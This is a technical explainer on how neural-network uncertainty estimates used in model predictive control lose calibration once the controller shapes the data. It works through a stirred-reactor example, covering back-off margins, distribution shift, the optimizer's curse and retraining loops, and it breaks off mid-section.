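# Do neural-network uncertainty estimates stay calibrated when a predictive controller acts on them?

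## Predictive control with a learned model

Model predictive control (MPC) runs a machine or an industrial process, which control engineers call the plant, by repeated planning. A computer uses a model of the plant to forecast what different sequences of control moves would do over the next few minutes or hours. It selects the best sequence, carries out only the first move, measures the plant again and makes a new plan. Karacelik (2025) reviews one branch of the field in *Integrating Bayesian methods with neural network–based model predictive control* and lists boilers, hydraulic turbines, ventilation systems, a surgical robot and an artificial pancreas among its applications.

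In classical predictive control, the model consists of physical equations. Many designers now use a neural network fitted to recorded data from the plant instead. Because the network can be wrong, they add an estimate of how large its errors are likely to be. Two common sources of that estimate are deep ensembles (several networks trained separately on the same task) and Bayesian neural networks (networks with a probability distribution over their weights). The estimate can determine how close to a safety limit the plant runs. An estimate that matches the network's errors on recorded data may not match them in operation, where the controller's actions determine which states the plant visits.

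### The loop on a stirred reactor

A stirred reactor is a tank into which feed flows, where a chemical reaction releases heat and a coolant carries the heat away. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) uses a standard version with two states, a concentration $c$ and a temperature $T$, and one input, the coolant flow $u$. In scaled units, the state one time step of length $h$ later is

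$$c^{+} = c + h\left(\frac{1-c}{\theta} - k\,c\,e^{-M/T}\right)$$

$$T^{+} = T + h\left(\frac{T_f - T}{\theta} + k\,c\,e^{-M/T} - \gamma u\,(T - T_c)\right)$$

The terms with $\theta$ represent fresh feed at temperature $T_f$ displacing the tank's contents. The exponential terms represent the reaction, which uses up the reactant, and the last term represents cooling by coolant at temperature $T_c$. The reaction releases heat and speeds up as the tank gets hotter, so operators of such a plant need a temperature limit.

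Suppose the limit is 420 K, the controller adjusts the coolant once a minute, and it plans ten minutes ahead. (The temperatures that follow are illustrative.) At 12:00 the sensors read 413.0 K. The optimiser tries a sequence of ten coolant settings. From the measured state and the first setting the model computes the temperature at 12:01; from its own 12:01 figure and the second setting it computes the temperature at 12:02, and so on to 12:10. A chain of this kind, in which each output becomes the next input, is a rollout. A cost function $\ell$ scores the result, for example by product made and coolant spent, and the optimiser adjusts the ten settings until the score stops improving. For a horizon of $H$ steps and a state $x = (c, T)$ the problem reads

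$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \quad T_k \le 420, \quad u_{\min}\le u_k\le u_{\max}$$

Suppose the best plan cuts the coolant to 60% for five minutes and then raises it so that the reactor levels off at the limit. The controller sets the valve to 60% and discards the other nine moves. At 12:01 the sensors read 414.1 K instead of the 413.8 K the model had forecast. The controller takes 414.1 K as its new starting point, moves the end of the horizon to 12:11 and solves the problem again.

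The new measurement every minute keeps small errors from accumulating, which is a large part of why MPC tolerates imperfect models. It helps less with keeping the plant within its limit. Landgraf, Völz and Graichen (2024) point out in *A software framework for stochastic model predictive control of nonlinear continuous-time systems* that a controller that ignores uncertainty may plan right up to the limit, and an error in the wrong direction then carries the plant past it. The simulated semi-batch reactor in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) has such a limit, at 420 K. Once the simulation included randomness, a conventional nonlinear MPC controller for that reactor had a 66% probability of violating a constraint.

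### A network in place of the equations

Writing down the reactor's equations takes knowledge of its chemistry, heat transfer and flows. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) explains why plants often lack such models: developing them takes deep process knowledge, large sites link many processes, and keeping a detailed model up to date may cost more than it returns. Using a neural network avoids most of this work. Engineers record states, inputs and the states that follow, then fit a function $f_\theta(x,u)$ that predicts the next state from the current state and input. This function replaces $f$ in the optimisation problem, and the rest of the control loop is unchanged.

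A designer who chooses a learned model gives up extrapolation. The exponential in the reaction term has the same form at 419 K as at 400 K, whether or not anyone has recorded data there, and Himmel and colleagues say physical equations extrapolate reliably under suitable assumptions. A network has no comparable constraint where it has no data. Useful data are also hard to get in this industry. Old records stop describing the present plant as equipment fouls and ages and operators change the regime, and new experiments are slow and often interrupt production. Hybrid models, which combine a few balance equations with a learned part, extrapolate better than purely learned ones but still leave some error.

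Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the plant or its sensors, and more data cannot reduce it. For example, the feed concentration of the reactor in *A Robust Model Predictive Control Method for Networked Control Systems* (2025) drifts by up to 0.5 mol/l in either direction, unknown to the controller, so even a model with perfect equations would make prediction errors. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data could reduce it. A network trained on few records above 415 K has high epistemic uncertainty near the temperature limit.

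### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the recipe that most later work follows. Each network has two outputs, a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. The designer trains $M$ of them, five by default, on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different shuffling of the records. The three researchers also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, and results got worse, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct records. The ensemble's forecast is the average of the $M$ distributions, with mean and variance

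$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first variance term is the noise that the networks have learned to expect. The second is their disagreement about the mean.

Suppose that at 12:01 five networks predict the reactor's temperature at 12:02. Their predictions are 415.2, 415.6, 415.0, 415.9 and 415.3 K, with a mean of 415.4 K. The squared deviations from that mean average 0.10 K². If the networks' own variances average 0.15 K², the total variance is 0.25 K², and its square root, the reported spread, is 0.5 K. An error that all five networks share does not increase their disagreement, which is one reason the spread tends to be too small.

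A Bayesian neural network (BNN) replaces the handful of networks with a continuum. The designer chooses a prior distribution over the weights $w$, and the data $D$ turn it into a posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which gives more probability to weight settings that fit the records well. The forecast averages over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

The same two variance terms apply, but the average is taken over the posterior instead of over members. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size. Karacelik sorts the approximations into variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior; sampling methods, which draw weight settings from it; and the Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights. According to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends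 on how rough the approximation is and whether the prior was sensible.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates epistemic uncertainty with relatively little computation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, runs the same input through the network many times and treats the variation between passes as epistemic uncertainty. Most of the computation is saved in training. In *Better Calibrated, Better Planned*, Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on one network design. Each tuning trial took 1.9 GPU-hours for a five-member ensemble and 0.4 to 0.7 for the methods that train a single network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout when the dropout rate is fixed, because a true posterior depends on the data.

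### What it means for a forecast to be calibrated

A forecast of a continuous quantity is a whole distribution, and its $p$-quantile is the value below which it places a probability of $p$. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define calibration through these quantiles. With $F_X^{-1}(p)$ for the $p$-quantile of the forecast given input $X$, the model is calibrated if

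$$P\bigl(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

To check this on the reactor, an engineer could collect a thousand forecasts and mark on each one the temperature below which it places 95% of its probability. For a Gaussian forecast, the mark is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. About 950 of the thousand actual temperatures should fall below their marks, and the same agreement should hold at 50%, 10% and every other level.

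The probability $P$ in the definition is taken over a population of states and inputs, so a model is calibrated only for a particular distribution of data. $P$ also averages over that population, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A model can pass the test even if its predicted spread is too wide in steady operation and too narrow at 419 K.

Coverage, the simplest measure in use, is the share of real outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. For a nominal 95% interval, $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$, it should be close to 95%. If the reported standard deviation is 0.5 K but that of the real errors is 1.5 K, the interval contains only about 49% of outcomes. (This figure and the worked figures below assume Gaussian errors with zero mean.) Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) caution in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* that good overall coverage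 does not imply good coverage at each point, and that widening the intervals is enough to raise coverage.

Sharpness, meaning how narrow the forecast distributions are, matters as well as calibration. A model that ignored the current state and always predicted the plant's long-run temperature distribution would be calibrated over the long run but useless for planning. Malik and colleagues argue that a planner should prioritize calibration when the two conflict.

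The negative log-likelihood (NLL) rewards both at once. For a Gaussian forecast of an outcome $y$ it is

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\left(2\pi\sigma^2\right)$$

and lower is better. Its first term punishes errors that are large for the stated spread, and the second punishes a large spread. The punishment is lopsided. With real errors of 1.5 K, a correct spread of 1.5 K gives an average NLL of 1.82, a spread three times too large gives 2.48, and one three times too small gives 4.73. Ensemble training usually minimises this same quantity. Its absolute value depends on the units, so it only serves to compare models on the same data.

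The uncertainty calibration error (UCE), which *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) extends from classification to regression, sorts $N$ forecasts into bins $B_k$ of similar reported variance and compares that variance with the squared error:

$$\text{UCE} = \sum_{k} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{mean squared error in } B_k - \text{mean reported variance in } B_k\,\bigr|$$

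A value of zero is perfect. For 0.5 K against 1.5 K, the measure is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2.0 K². Because it uses squared units, a few large errors can dominate it.

These measures often disagree, so a single good score is weak evidence of calibration. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, trained a five-network ensemble on a noisy cosine curve with a gap in the middle of the data, then tested it across the whole range, including the gap. The ensemble's NLL was 36.4, compared with −1.6 for the distribution that generated the data. Its calibration error, which sums squared deviations between nominal and observed frequencies, was 0.0145 compared with 0.0001, a difference a reader could easily overlook. They nonetheless prefer the calibration error as the most stable and interpretable of the four measures they tried. Wibbeke and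 colleagues compared more measures on 26 datasets and recommend others, chiefly a version of the UCE that divides each bin's mismatch by its reported spread. They also warn that a researcher could choose whichever measure makes a method look best.

### Ranking and scale

Much of the disagreement comes from running together two properties. Ranking is whether larger reported spreads go with larger errors. Scale is whether the spreads have the right size. Suppose the reactor spends equal time in four conditions, and two models with identical mean forecasts report different spreads:

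| Condition | Real error, standard deviation (K) | Spread from model A (K) | Spread from model B (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Feed change | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Near the limit | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Start-up | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Model A's reported spreads rank the conditions perfectly, but its overconfidence ratio, the real error's standard deviation divided by the reported spread, is 3 in every condition. Multiplying every spread by 3 would correct this. Model B's spreads are about right on average but carry no information about where the errors are larger, which no multiplier can correct. The UCE is about 2.2 K² for model A and 0.1 K² for model B, so B looks far better on this measure alone.

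Casado-Pérez and colleagues found both patterns in simulations of boats mapping an oil spill. Their deep ensembles ranked the errors fairly well but had the worst UCE of the four methods under every planner. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that derives its uncertainty mainly from the distance to past samples, had a moderate UCE and the poorest ranking. Ranking mattered more for their purpose, because the planners rescaled each uncertainty map to run from 0 to 1 and sent the boats where it was highest. A controller that must keep a temperature within a limit in kelvin can't rescale the uncertainty this way, because it needs the absolute size.

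### Three uses of the spread

MPC designers feed the spread into the optimisation in three main ways. One is to add a penalty to the objective, which becomes $\sum_k \bigl(\ell(x_k,u_k) + \lambda\sigma_k^2\bigr)$. The optimiser then avoids plans that pass through states with a large spread unless their stage costs $\ell$ are low enough to offset the penalty. Designers tune the weight $\lambda$, and if every spread is three times too small, making $\lambda$ nine times larger restores the intended behaviour. A penalty can therefore still work when the spread is badly scaled, as long as it ranks states well.

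Another approach is a scenario tree, also called multi-stage MPC. Instead of a single forecast for 12:02, the controller considers three, such as the mean of 415.4 K and the values two spreads either side, 414.4 and 416.4 K. Each branches again at the next step, giving nine scenarios that run to the end of the horizon. The first coolant setting must be the same in all nine, because at 12:01 nobody can tell which will come true. Later settings may differ, since measurements will have arrived by then, and this makes the plan less conservative than a single sequence that must suit every case. All nine scenarios must respect the limit. If real errors are three times the reported spread, the reactor temperature will often fall outside the outermost branches, where the controller has not checked the plan against the limit.

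*Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (2025) compares a controller that uses a plain network with versions that branch on a model's uncertainty. The controller with the plain network, trained on 50,000 points, violated its constraints in more than 30% of cases. The versions that branched on uncertainty had smaller average violations, but they had a higher operating cost per step and took longer to solve.

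The back-off is the use most exposed to a wrong scale. It is a margin that the controller keeps from a limit to allow for forecast error. The designer replaces the hard limit with a chance constraint, $P(T \le 420) \ge 1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed breach rate. For a Gaussian forecast this is the same as

$$\mu + z_{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma \le 420$$

where $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution. With an allowed breach rate of 5%, $z$ is 1.645, and a reported spread of 0.5 K gives a margin of 0.82 K. The forecast mean may go no higher than 419.18 K.

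The margin usually has to grow further along the horizon, because uncertainty about the temperature at 12:02 feeds into the forecast for 12:03. If each minute adds an independent error of 0.5 K and earlier errors persist in full, the spread four steps ahead is 1.0 K and the margin is 1.64 K. Landgraf and colleagues note that growth is not inevitable, since a stable plant damps old errors. If only 80% of each deviation carried over to the next minute, the spread would level off at about 0.83 K.

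In this reactor hotter running makes more product, so the optimiser pushes the temperature up to the tightened limit and holds it there. Now let the real error have a standard deviation of 1.5 K. The margin of 0.82 K is worth only 0.55 standard deviations, and the reactor exceeds 420 K about 29% of the time, nearly six times the rate the designer allowed. The right margin would have been 2.47 K. The same arithmetic for other overconfidence ratios, with the reported spread fixed at 0.5 K, gives:

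| Overconfidence ratio | Real error, standard deviation (K) | Actual breach rate | Margin needed for 5% (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 14% | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 21% | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 29% | 2.47 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 37% | 4.11 |

Most of the increase in breaches comes at low ratios. A ratio of 1.5, which might look tolerable on a calibration plot, already nearly triples the breach rate. These rates assume that the controller keeps the plant at the tightened limit, as an economic optimiser tends to do. Breaches will be less frequent if the plant approaches the limit only occasionally, and more frequent if the model also forecasts too low on average. The 5% rate is per step, so even if the spread were exactly right, an hour at the tightened limit would have about a 95% chance of at least one breach, assuming independent errors.

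Some designers drop the Gaussian assumption and use the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any error distribution with the stated mean and variance. At 5% it requires a margin of 4.36 spreads, or 2.18 K in this example. With a real error of 1.5 K the breach rate would then be about 7%, so the larger margin happens to compensate for most of a threefold overconfidence. When the spread is accurate, the extra margin reduces production. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) describes the resulting policies as overly conservative and shrinks the margin with a tuning factor between 0 and 1. If the designer tunes that factor in simulations on the same overconfident model, the tuning also removes the accidental protection against overconfidence.

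## Why the closed loop changes the data

In the back-off arithmetic, the real error had a fixed size. In a running reactor, its size depends on the state and the coolant setting. The controller chooses the setting, which affects the states the plant reaches a few minutes later, so the controller influences how large the model's errors are. This is true of any predictive model, whether its spread comes from an ensemble, a Bayesian network or a Gaussian process.

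### Calibration refers to one joint distribution

Each record of the reactor has a state $x$, an input $u$ and an outcome $y$, the temperature a minute later. How often a given combination occurs depends on three factors:

$$p(x,u,y) = d(x)\,\pi(u \mid x)\,T(y \mid x,u)$$

Here $d(x)$ is how often the plant is in state $x$, $\pi(u \mid x)$ is how often the controller or a human operator applies input $u$ there, and $T$ is the plant's response, including noise. The definition of calibration averages over the product of these three terms. Engineers usually collect their records under an earlier controller or manual operation, which gives the training distribution $P$. When the predictive controller takes over, its rule replaces the old $\pi$, and $d$ also shifts because different inputs lead to different states. The new product is the closed-loop distribution $Q$. *Decision-Relevant Forecast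 Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) defines calibration directly on the histories and forecasts that a controller produces in operation, and notes that changing the controller can change their distribution.

Let $e$ be any feature of the forecast error, such as the actual temperature minus the forecast. Let $r = Q/P$ be the ratio of the two densities, which measures how many times more often a combination occurs in the closed loop than in the records. Then

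$$\mathbb{E}_Q[e] = \mathbb{E}_P[r\,e] = \mathbb{E}_P[e] + \mathrm{Cov}_P(r,e)$$

The second equality holds because $r$ averages to 1 under $P$. A test on recorded data estimates only $\mathbb{E}_P[e]$ and does not constrain the covariance.

Suppose half the reactor's records come from cool running, where the forecast is 1 K too high, and half from hot running, where it is 1 K too low. The errors cancel, so the model passes a test for bias. If a controller then spends 80% of its time in hot running, the ratio of each condition's frequency under control to its frequency in the records is 1.6 for hot running and 0.4 for cool. The forecast is now 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 K too low on average, which is dangerous because the reactor is hotter than predicted.

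Coverage behaves the same way, with $e$ equal to 1 when the outcome falls inside the interval and 0 otherwise. In this example the model reports a spread of 1 K everywhere:

| | Share of records | Share of closed-loop time | Ratio $r$ | Real error, standard deviation (K) | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool running | 90% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.90 | 97.1% |
| Near the limit | 10% | 80% | 8 | 1.65 | 76.5% |

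Coverage is 95.0% over the records and 80.6% in the closed loop, although neither the model nor the reactor has changed.

Even if the states visited do not change, forecast errors that cancel on average can still mislead the controller. Preciado gives a case with two equally common situations. The outcome exceeds the forecast by a fixed amount in one and falls short by the same amount in the other, so the forecast is unbiased overall. But the value of the chosen plan rises with the outcome in the first situation and falls with it in the second, so the forecast underestimates the plan's value by the same amount every time.

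A model avoids this problem if its forecast distribution is correct at every state and input. As long as $T$ stays the same, $r$ depends only on $x$ and $u$, so an error that averages to zero at each $(x,u)$ has no covariance with $r$. According to Preciado, exact calibration at every history is often too much to require of learned forecasters. Tests on recorded data rarely check calibration this strictly because they average over many states.

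### Changed inputs and a changed plant

If $d$ and $\pi$ change while $T$ stays fixed, statisticians call the change covariate shift. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of a predictive controller as covariate shift. The controller drives a car among pedestrians it cannot control. It sees different situations from those in its calibration data, but the paper assumes that the error distribution in any given situation stays the same.

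In principle, weighting each recorded error by $r$ before computing the interval corrects for covariate shift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, credit the method to Tibshirani and colleagues and point out that the ratio must be known or well approximated. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. With the ratios in the table, the hundred records near the limit get 80% of the weight, so a thousand records carry about as much information on closed-loop errors as 155 fresh closed-loop records would. If the controller takes the plant somewhere the records don't cover, the ratio is infinite there and no weighting can help.

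Weighting old records by state does not correct for a change in $T$. Fouling on the cooling surfaces, for example, changes the temperature that follows from a given state and valve position, so the old records no longer describe the current plant. Barber and colleagues propose giving older records smaller, fixed weights, which compensates for unknown drift as long as the drift is small.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart when the records lack a variable that mattered. Suppose operators received a laboratory assay of the feed each morning and opened the coolant valve further when the feed was rich, but nobody stored the assays. In the records, high coolant goes with rich feed and extra heat, so a network trained on them underestimates the effect of the coolant. A controller without the assay sets the valve for other reasons, so the association between valve and feed disappears. The reactor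 itself is the same, but the distribution of $y$ given the recorded $x$ and $u$ has changed. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the standard formulation of the general theory of models that alter their own data lets deployment change both the inputs and the outcomes that follow from them.

### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

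$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. "The outcome falls inside the stated interval" is an event, so

$$\text{coverage under } Q \;\ge\; \text{coverage under } P - d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) derives this bound for conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from a model's errors on held-out records, but the argument applies however the interval was made. At a distance of 0.3, the guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval falls to 60%.

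The guarantee is a worst-case bound, which coverage reaches only if all the shifted time goes from conditions where the interval always contains the true value to conditions where it never does. In the table above, the controller shifts 70% of the operating time from cool running to the limit, so the distance is 0.7. The bound is then 25%, while the real coverage is 80.6%.

Barber and colleagues get a tighter bound by comparing the distributions of the errors instead of the full records. Differences between the records that don't change the model's errors then no longer affect the bound. For the reactor, the distance between the error distributions is about 0.20, and the guarantee rises to 75%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. This distance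 is never larger than total variation and is often much smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound guarantees nothing, while the new bound supports a 90% interval.

These results assume that the calibration records all come from one distribution. Barber and colleagues also cover records whose distribution drifts. They measure the distance between the distributions of the whole sequence before and after the new point swaps places with an old one. For independent data, this distance can reach $2d - d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the two points' distributions. If $d$ is 0.3 for every record, a 90% interval is guaranteed only 39% coverage.

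An engineer who knew the distance could widen the interval to compensate. Wang and colleagues do this by taking the $(1-\gamma+\delta)$ quantile of the recorded errors instead of the $(1-\gamma)$ quantile, which guarantees a miss rate of at most $\gamma$ when the distance is at most $\delta$. This works only if $\delta$ is smaller than $\gamma$. For a 5% miss rate, the correction fails once the distance reaches 0.05, which is a small shift for a new controller. They therefore divide the state space into small regions and calibrate in each one. They assume that the error distribution changes smoothly with the state inside a region, so a small enough region keeps the distance below $\gamma$. However, each region needs its own calibration records, including regions the old controller seldom entered.

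The distance is difficult to estimate. Correia and Louizos call estimating it impractical without access to the two densities, and a controller that has not yet run has produced no samples from $Q$.

### Selection by the optimiser

An optimiser compares many candidate plans and picks the one with the lowest forecast cost. This favours good plans, but also plans whose cost the model underestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option turns out worse than forecast on average, even if every individual forecast is unbiased.

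The proof is short. Let $c_i$ be the real cost of plan $i$ and $\hat c_i$ its forecast cost. Let plan $*$ have the lowest forecast cost and plan $b$ the lowest real cost. Then $c_* \ge c_b$ and $\hat c_* \le \hat c_b$, so

$$c_* - \hat c_* \;\ge\; c_b - \hat c_b$$

The right-hand side averages to zero because the forecasts are unbiased. The left-hand side is the disappointment, and its average therefore can't be negative.

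The effect is easy to calculate when all plans have the same real cost and independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $s$. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the distribution of the largest of $n$ errors as $F(v)^n$, where $F$ is the distribution of one error, because the largest is below $v$ only if all of them are. With 100 plans, the chance that no predicted cost is too low by more than $1.96s$ is $0.975^{100}$, or about 8%. The other 92% of the time, the controller chooses a plan whose real cost lies outside its 95% interval.

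| Candidate plans | Average optimism of the chosen plan | Real cost outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.85 $s$ | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 $s$ | 22% |
| 100 | 2.51 $s$ | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 $s$ | nearly always |

The forecasts are calibrated over the candidates, with 95 of the 100 intervals containing the real cost on average, but the optimiser picks from the other five. It gives one plan a ratio $r$ of 100 and the rest 0, and the error $e$ partly determines which plan gets the 100, so the covariance between $r$ and $e$ is about as large as it can be. The trained network is also fixed. If it underestimates the heating that follows from a certain coolant setting, the optimiser will choose that setting again whenever the state recurs, and repetition will not average the error away.

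The effect is largest when the plans' real costs are equal. It shrinks when some plans are clearly better, because the forecasts then mostly identify them correctly. With three options, the average disappointment is 0.85 $s$ when their real values are equal, 0.54 $s$ when the values lie one $s$ apart, and 0.21 $s$ when they lie two $s$ apart. The last two figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). A simulation error in the original paper had put them at 0.22 $s$ and 0.05 $s$.

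Correlation between the errors also weakens the effect. An error shared by all plans, such as one in the estimated feed temperature, shifts every forecast equally and so doesn't affect which plan the optimiser chooses. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average optimism shrinks by a factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For 100 plans and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.77 $s$, and the real cost lies outside the interval about 40% of the time. At a correlation of 0.9, the average optimism is 0.79 $s$ and the real cost lies outside the interval about 11% of the time, still about twice the nominal rate. Noise in the plant likewise weakens the effect, because it arrives after the optimiser has chosen.

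Candidate plans in MPC all start from the same state and run through the same network, so their errors should correlate strongly, and neighbouring plans will have almost the same error. A search over ten coolant settings covers far more than 100 plans. The correlation reduces the effect and the larger search increases it, so the arithmetic alone does not determine how large it is on a given plant.

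Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, as Ben-Haim summarises it, is to put a prior on the real values, combine it with the forecasts and choose by the posterior mean. Extreme forecasts then shrink towards the prior, and the expected disappointment is zero. A Bayesian neural network with an exact posterior and a correct prior would already have this protection. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions.

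### What a calibrated model guarantees about a policy

Given this, a theorem by Malik and colleagues seems surprisingly strong. They prove that, for a system with discrete states, a policy has the same value under the real dynamics as under any calibrated model of them. A policy is a rule for choosing inputs, and its value is the total reward it earns, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

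The value in the theorem is an average over $\sigma_\pi$, the stationary distribution of the policy $\pi$, meaning the long-run share of time that the system spends in each state when $\pi$ runs it. In the appendix they define calibration with respect to the joint distribution

$$\mathbb{P}(s,a,s') = \sigma_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a)$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. This has the same form as the product at the start, with the policy under evaluation in every place where a controller appears. The model must be calibrated on the closed-loop distribution of the very policy whose value the designer wants to know.

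The reason becomes clear from the argument. The value at a state is the reward $R(s)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected value at the next state. Average this over $\sigma_\pi$. After one real step the states again have distribution $\sigma_\pi$, so the average value $V$ satisfies

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma_\pi}[R] + \gamma V, \qquad V = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_\pi}[R]}{1-\gamma}$$

If the next state is drawn from the model instead, the equation and its solution stay the same. When a calibrated model gives a state the probability $p$, that state follows a fraction $p$ of the time, so the model's forecasts, averaged over $\mathbb{P}$, reproduce the real distribution of next states. If the forecasts are averaged over any other distribution, calibration no longer guarantees this match.

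Calibration can fail badly when a new controller acts on a model's estimates. Suppose the old controller used a high coolant flow 90% of the time, which never led to an overshoot of the temperature limit, and a low flow 10% of the time, which led to one in 20% of cases. A crude model that predicts a 2% overshoot probability regardless of the flow is perfectly calibrated on the old controller's data, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20% = 2%. A new controller planning with this model always chooses low flow, because it makes more product at the same predicted risk. Overshoots then occur 20% of the time, ten times the predicted rate.

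Even on the correct distribution, the guarantee covers only the average value over all the states a policy visits, whereas the controller at 12:01 has to rank coolant settings from one particular state. The calibrated model described earlier, which ignores the current state, satisfies the theorem but cannot rank the settings. The theorem is best read as a check on a policy that is already running. It does not justify using the model to find a better policy, although recalibrated models did earn higher rewards in most of Malik and colleagues' planning tasks.

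### The circle of retraining

The model can be refitted on data from the new controller, but the refitted model produces a different controller, which produces different data again. Malik and colleagues build this refitting into their algorithm. Each round runs the planner with the current model, adds the new transitions to all earlier data, and splits the total into a training set and a calibration set. It then refits the network and recalibrates it, adjusting its stated probabilities to match the calibration set.

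Perdomo and colleagues set out a general theory of such circles in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model with parameters $\theta$, once in use, generates data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Retraining means

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\bigl[\ell(\theta, z)\bigr]$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. A stable point is a model that retraining on its own data leaves unchanged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states three conditions under which retraining converges to a unique stable point. The loss must be strongly convex, curving upwards at a rate of at least $m$ in every direction. It must be smooth, so that its gradient changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the parameters or the data. And the sensitivity $\varepsilon$, the amount by which the data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters, must satisfy

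$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\beta}$$

Under these conditions, the distance to the stable point shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

Suppose the reactor's engineers re-estimate only the spread $\sigma$ used to set the back-off after every production campaign. A larger spread means a larger margin and cooler running, where errors are smaller. If a campaign run with spread $\sigma_t$ produces errors with a standard deviation of $2.4 - 0.5\sigma_t$, the engineers use that value as the next spread. Starting from 0.5 K, the estimates run 2.15, 1.33, 1.74, 1.53 and settle at 1.6 K, where the spread matches the errors that result from using it. They converge because the sensitivity of 0.5 is below $m/\beta$, which is 1 for a least-squares fit. If the errors respond more steeply, as $2.2 - 1.2\sigma_t$,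 the spread matches the errors at 1.0 K, but starting from 0.9 K gives 1.12, 0.86, 1.17, 0.79, and the swings keep growing.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* guarantees convergence only if all three conditions hold, and a neural network fails one of them because its loss is not convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) does not require this convexity, but places a stronger condition on how the data respond to the model. That condition is doubtful for MPC, because a tiny change in the model can make the optimiser switch to a quite different plan.

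If the controller's response to the spread jumps, there may be no stable point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* also illustrates this possibility. Suppose the controller runs the reactor near the limit when the spread is below 1 K and in cool, steady conditions otherwise. The real error is 1.5 K near the limit and 0.6 K in cool running. Refitting the spread to data from near the limit gives 1.5 K, so the controller switches to cool running. Refitting it to the cool data gives 0.6 K, so the controller returns to the limit. Pooling all past data, as Malik and colleagues do, damps these swings. The pooled spread then settles around 1 K, which is too small near the limit and too large in cool running.

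Some recent work accepts the circle and limits its speed. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calibrates an error bound $q_j$ on data from policy $\pi_j$ and, before switching to $\pi_{j+1}$, enlarges it in proportion to the change of policy:

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta_T\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert_\infty$$

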